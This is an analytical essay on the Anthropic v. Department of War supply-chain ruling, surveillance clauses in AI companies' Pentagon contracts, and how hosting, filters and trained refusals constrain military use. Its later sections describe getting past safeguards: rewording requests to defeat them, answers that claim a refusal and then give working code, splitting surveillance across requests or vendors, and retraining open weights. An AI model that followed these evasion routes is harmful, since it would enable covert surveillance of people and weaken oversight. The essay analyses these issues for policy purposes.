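Section 4713 has a broader definition of supply chain risk, and the case depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals could deny the Pentagon a function it needs.

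Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That argument is stronger than Michael's warning about a mid-war shutdown, since the military will want newer models. Lin countered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it.

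The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In one 2025 case, which the government cited repeatedly before Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a trained restriction can interfere with legitimate work, but it did not involve the surveillance clause.

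The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI company, because every developer shapes its model through training. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deceit, so it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

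In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also disagreed with the majority, arguing that it relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to different threats. Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, whereas the 2010 law that became Section 3252 used "an adversary".

### Did the Pentagon punish speech or refuse a contract?

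Bot Mutiny reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Both held that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government had seriously harmed the company.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the majority reasoned from the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected its term. The majority dismissed Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as a poor guide to whether the action was lawful.

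The timing cannot settle the question, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same public statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it gives both reasons, with complaints about the contract terms and about Anthropic's conduct in the press.

The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. If the government had mixed motives, that difference could decide the case. Henderson did not reach the question because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion.

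### What the rulings mean for the next supplier

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, was among those who supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. That forecast rests on only three earlier cases in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. In California, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

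Unless the full court changes the result, the Pentagon can respond to a supplier that insists on a surveillance clause by excluding its product from military systems and from other contractors' defence work, even if the company has been honest about its limits. Section 4713 also gives this power to the heads of other agencies, so a civilian department could try the same argument.

The risk is probably greatest for a company whose model the Pentagon already uses. The Pentagon can turn down a new bidder that asks for such a clause, but it already relied on systems with Anthropic's product built in. A supplier might try to distinguish its case from Anthropic's by showing that its limit exists only in the contract and that its model would not refuse the task. But the majority also relied on the dispute over what Anthropic's contract allowed, so this defence might fail.

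Lin's ruling gives suppliers some protection against wider retaliation, such as a government-wide ban. A supplier that objects in public would have a stronger claim than one that quietly refuses a term, because a claim of retaliation for speech requires some speech to protect.

### What the record does not show about surveillance

The two rulings don't describe the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or asking Anthropic to allow a particular surveillance operation. The specific incidents behind the government's case were the health agency's refused prompts and the operation in Venezuela. Neither court had to decide what counts as mass surveillance or whether any of it is legal.

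The Pentagon may have insisted on removing the clause because it objected on principle to any supplier's limit, as it said, rather than because it planned to do what the clause forbade. But Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", which implies that they prohibited something legal. The terms also covered autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether he had surveillance in mind.

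Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon staff give Claude, so it might never have known if they had used it to profile Americans before February 2026.

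## Can an AI company's restrictions be enforced, and do they add protection?

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day President Trump banned Anthropic's products, and said its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Other companies have since signed deals, and little of what they agreed to is public.

### What each company agreed to

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would supply AI for its classified networks. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and does not mention surveillance. In July Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Defense Secretary for the full contracts. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether those terms allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

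Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had accepted "all lawful use" by 23 February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft accepted similar terms. Microsoft's ordinary terms of service ban mass surveillance of civilians, but neither side has said whether that ban applies to the Pentagon.

Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon in April. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the two sides agreed the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that phrase applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the deal would allow mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. Google cannot veto a use and must adjust its safety filters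 when the government asks, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the deal "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

| Company | Surveillance terms for the Pentagon | Who controls the filters | Public evidence |
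|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned mass surveillance of Americans; the Pentagon rejected this in February | Anthropic could not block requests | Court findings |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, but no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | OpenAI, by its own account | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
| Google | Any lawful purpose, with a statement against domestic mass surveillance | Google, but it must adjust them on request | Press reports |
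| xAI | All lawful use | Unknown | Press reports |
| Microsoft | Lawful operational use | Unknown | The Pentagon's announcement and press reports |

### OpenAI's wording, tested on three uses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the fullest published terms. The February text lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" are the surveillance laws and orders listed in the text. Because those laws and orders already allow agencies to do a great deal of surveillance, the prohibition added little protection.

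After employees and customers protested, the two sides added two sentences on 2 March. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

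Suppose an official wants the model to search location data bought from a broker to find every phone at the protest in Columbus. The February text probably allowed this, because the agencies consider such purchases lawful, but the March text seems to forbid it.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new restriction went beyond current law. But in comments that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, he described how a determined Pentagon lawyer could get around it. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has its FISA meaning, which is about acquiring communications, so analysing bought records doesn't count. This argument is weak because it would leave the mention of bought data with no effect, and judges usually avoid reading contracts that way. The lawyer could also argue that a single search is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring",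 since both words suggest continuing activity. This argument is harder to dismiss because the published text defines neither word.

Suppose the model reads everything in Tarik's account, which is held as foreign intelligence, and writes a paragraph on each American who wrote to him. The Pentagon could say that Tarik was the target and the paragraph on Ruth Keller was a by-product, so nobody "intentionally" used the system to watch her. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, warns that the word "intentionally" could "swallow the prohibition" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

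OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That would keep the model away from the NSA's stores of Section 702 messages. But OpenAI has not published the wording, so we can't tell whether the restriction also covers intelligence staff in the Army or at a regional military command.

Suppose an official asks the model to compile the political views of Ruth, a protester, from her posts and purchased records. Anthropic's prohibition would not have applied, because it covered only mass surveillance and this is a profile of one person. OpenAI's March text gives an individual more protection because it does not contain the word "mass". The Pentagon could still claim a lawful reason, such as protecting a military base, and argue that the prohibition applies only as far as the law does. OpenAI's text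 would not protect a foreign student at the same protest, because it covers only US persons and nationals.

The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, called the March text a significant improvement but cautioned that it is hard to be sure without seeing the full contract. Other clauses could change all three answers.

### Usage policies and contract clauses

A usage policy is the company's own list of forbidden uses, and the company can rewrite it at any time. In 2025, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, but it also lets the company agree to different limits with government customers. OpenAI's policy restricts the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals",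 which, as Gizmodo pointed out, may not cover legal monitoring.

A company can look for violations on its ordinary service and close accounts, but it may be unable to see any of how its model is used on a classified network. The Pentagon also may not accept the company's usage policy. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

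A contract clause is harder for the company to drop quietly, because the customer has agreed to it. But the clause does not by itself let the company see what the customer is doing, so the company would also need a right to inspect the system's records. Tillipman explains that an ordinary federal contract gives the government unusual powers to order changes or end the deal for its own convenience. If the company thinks the government has broken the terms, the company must usually keep working and seek a remedy later, normally money.

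The Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules and leave the company with only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the surveillance would already have happened.

OpenAI also says its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that contract law does not usually work that way. The published wording supports the essay, because it gives the date of the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons but does not specify which version of the surveillance rules applies. A president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, and Justice Department lawyers once advised that he could depart from it without rewriting it.

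### Control over hosting and filters

OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud and says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model. It can update the classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as acceptable or not. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. It also places engineers with security clearances alongside military users.

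If this works as OpenAI describes, the company could notice a forbidden request and block it before anyone receives an answer. Anthropic could do neither, according to the undisputed facts in its lawsuit. This supports OpenAI's claim that its controls are stronger. Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control over hosting could restrict the Pentagon more than the explicit prohibitions Anthropic wanted.

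How much OpenAI can see is secret. The Intercept obtained an amended version of OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, in which the government had blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight". The documents The Intercept received on xAI and Google have no such section, but this is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for xAI's and Google's agreements on classified networks.

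Tillipman asks which term takes precedence if OpenAI's filters block something lawful, the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses or OpenAI's control over the filters. The published excerpts do not settle this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped the quality of the models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The protection therefore depends partly on how much the Pentagon needs OpenAI. If a company cuts off service over a disputed use, the government could also treat it as it treated Anthropic.

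Some limits would be easier to build into a filter than others. Software could check location records for coordinates inside the United States and, if it found any, hold the request until a cleared employee had reviewed it. Identifying Americans in intercepted messages would be difficult for software, as it is for analysts. Software also could not check whether the official had a warrant unless someone supplied one.

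### Refusals trained into the model

A company can train a model to decline certain requests. Of the four restrictions, only this one works without the company seeing how the model is used, because the model keeps its training when it runs on a closed network. The company can change this behaviour in the next version, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it away. If the model refuses, the official can reword the request or try another model, and the company may never find out.

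The Pentagon has tried to reduce such refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and that OpenAI rejected it.

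The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar rule. According to Tillipman, its draft clause would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested how ChatGPT handles requests for help with surveillance. They sent 110 requests to the free public version between March and May, half in plain language and half worded to get around its safeguards. One person judged whether each answer gave substantive help. ChatGPT did not give substantive help with 40 per cent of the plain requests and 27 per cent of the others. When the researchers retried the 22 plain requests that had failed, adding wording meant to defeat the safeguards, ChatGPT helped with eight of them.

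| Category of request | Number | Share without substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 56% |
| Automated surveillance with little human review | 15 | 47% |
| Surveillance software | 17 | 35% |
| Inferring private traits | 16 | 31% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 29% |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 20% |
| Systems that combine several of these | 12 | 8% |
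| All requests | 110 | 34% |

ChatGPT held back on only one of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, though these seem the most dangerous. In a few answers, it said it was refusing and then supplied working code for a narrower version of the task.

These rates do not predict how ChatGPT would treat a typical request. The researchers developed their requests by testing them on ChatGPT, and many described technical work that also has legitimate uses. OpenAI does not disclose which model the public site was running. Two AI models also judged the answers and agreed with the human judge 85 to 96 per cent of the time, so the scoring seems reasonably consistent.

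The study mostly tested advice, designs and code, so it doesn't show how a Pentagon version would handle real records about Americans. It gives a reason to doubt that ordinary safety training covers surveillance well. A request to match faces from hundreds of cameras looks like an engineering problem, and the model has no information about who will use the result.

### Could models refuse illegal orders?

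In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars proposed that developers build "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to, especially in government work. An official who wants something illegal done usually needs other people to do it, and some of them may refuse or expose it, as Christopher Pyle exposed the Army's spying. An AI agent that obeys every instruction would remove that obstacle.

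The proposal has an advantage over a company's own red lines, because the model would apply rules that Congress and the courts made. It also fits an "any lawful use" clause, at least on paper, since refusing an illegal order does not limit any lawful use. The draft clause for civilian agencies might allow it too, because obeying the law is not a "discretionary" policy.

Developers would have to decide whose view of the law the model follows. John Yoo's legal opinion supporting Stellar Wind came about a month after the programme began. From then on, a model trained to defer to the Justice Department would have complied with requests to assist the programme. A model trained to assess legality independently might have refused, but then the developer's reading of FISA would have overridden the government's. Location data from brokers raises the same problem today, because the courts have not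 settled whether agencies may buy it without a warrant.

The model would also lack facts it needs to judge whether a request is legal. Summarising one person's messages may be legal with a warrant and illegal without one. An official could falsely claim to have a warrant, and a model on a closed network might have no way to check. If it refused whenever it was unsure, it would block a lot of legitimate intelligence work. A more workable design would have the model refuse clear violations and, in doubtful cases, ask for the legal basis and record the answer, which would be evidence against the official if it were false.

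Such a model could have helped prevent a search like the FBI's query on 19,000 campaign donors, if it had been told that the messages were collected under Section 702 and given the query rules. It would not prevent surveillance that the law permits, where the gaps in protection are largest.

### If one company refuses, will another do the work?

The Pentagon can buy from other suppliers, and it says its agreements prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one company. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want". The Pentagon may not even need a leading model as a replacement. Open-weight models were among the best in Wen and Li's experiment on identifying people, and an agency could retrain one without the developer knowing.

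An official could also split the work so that no single request looks like surveillance. One request could list the phones in an area, another could match them to home addresses, and a third could summarise the owners' posts. A filter that checks requests one at a time would probably miss the pattern. A host that could see the whole series might catch it, unless the official gave each part to a different company's model.

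Supporters of company limits reply that switching takes time. xAI and OpenAI signed in February, but Mowshowitz wrote in early March that neither company's model was ready for the classified networks. At the end of April, Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models. So the Pentagon could not replace a leading supplier immediately, but it kept access to Claude while it looked for alternatives. According to a *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it.

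Delay may also matter less for surveillance than for a military operation, because an agency that wants to profile protesters can often wait a few months. Much of the cost fell on Anthropic, which gives other companies a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Publicity had a clearer effect. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some ChatGPT users boycotted it. Altman conceded that OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and within days the Pentagon had agreed to the wording about commercially acquired information. On paper, that wording restricts something that agencies believe the law allows. Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon accepted it from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for seeking something similar.

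The dispute also left a record. A federal court established what Anthropic could and could not see, members of Congress drafted bills on military AI, and anyone can now compare the Pentagon's assurances with the terms it sought. Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, wrote that the Pentagon insisted until the end on using Claude to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If he is right, the clause blocked something the Pentagon wanted to do, but the court rulings do not confirm his account.

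The objection that companies are unelected has some force. Google's reversal and OpenAI's hurried amendment show how quickly companies can loosen or tighten their terms. But when a company openly declines to sell a service, the government is still free to buy it elsewhere, and Congress can overrule company policy by passing a law. Secret terms are harder to defend, because voters can't read them to judge what they allow or forbid.

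The evidence best supports an arrangement in which the company hosts the model, can see requests, and has a contract defining what it may block. If the company can't see requests, a contract clause relies on the customer's honesty. A usage policy gives little protection once the customer has a right to all lawful uses. Trained refusals can stop careless or openly abusive requests, but they are too easy to work around to be the main safeguard. The evidence for hosting is still indirect, because there is no public case of OpenAI's filters stopping the Pentagon from watching Americans.

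An agency's searches of its own data usually have no outside witness. A hosting company could be most useful in that role, keeping its own record of the requests where the agency could not alter it. In August OpenAI announced an initiative, described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to give oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. Access to OpenAI's records of Pentagon requests would help those bodies more, but the Pentagon would have to allow it or Congress would have to require it.
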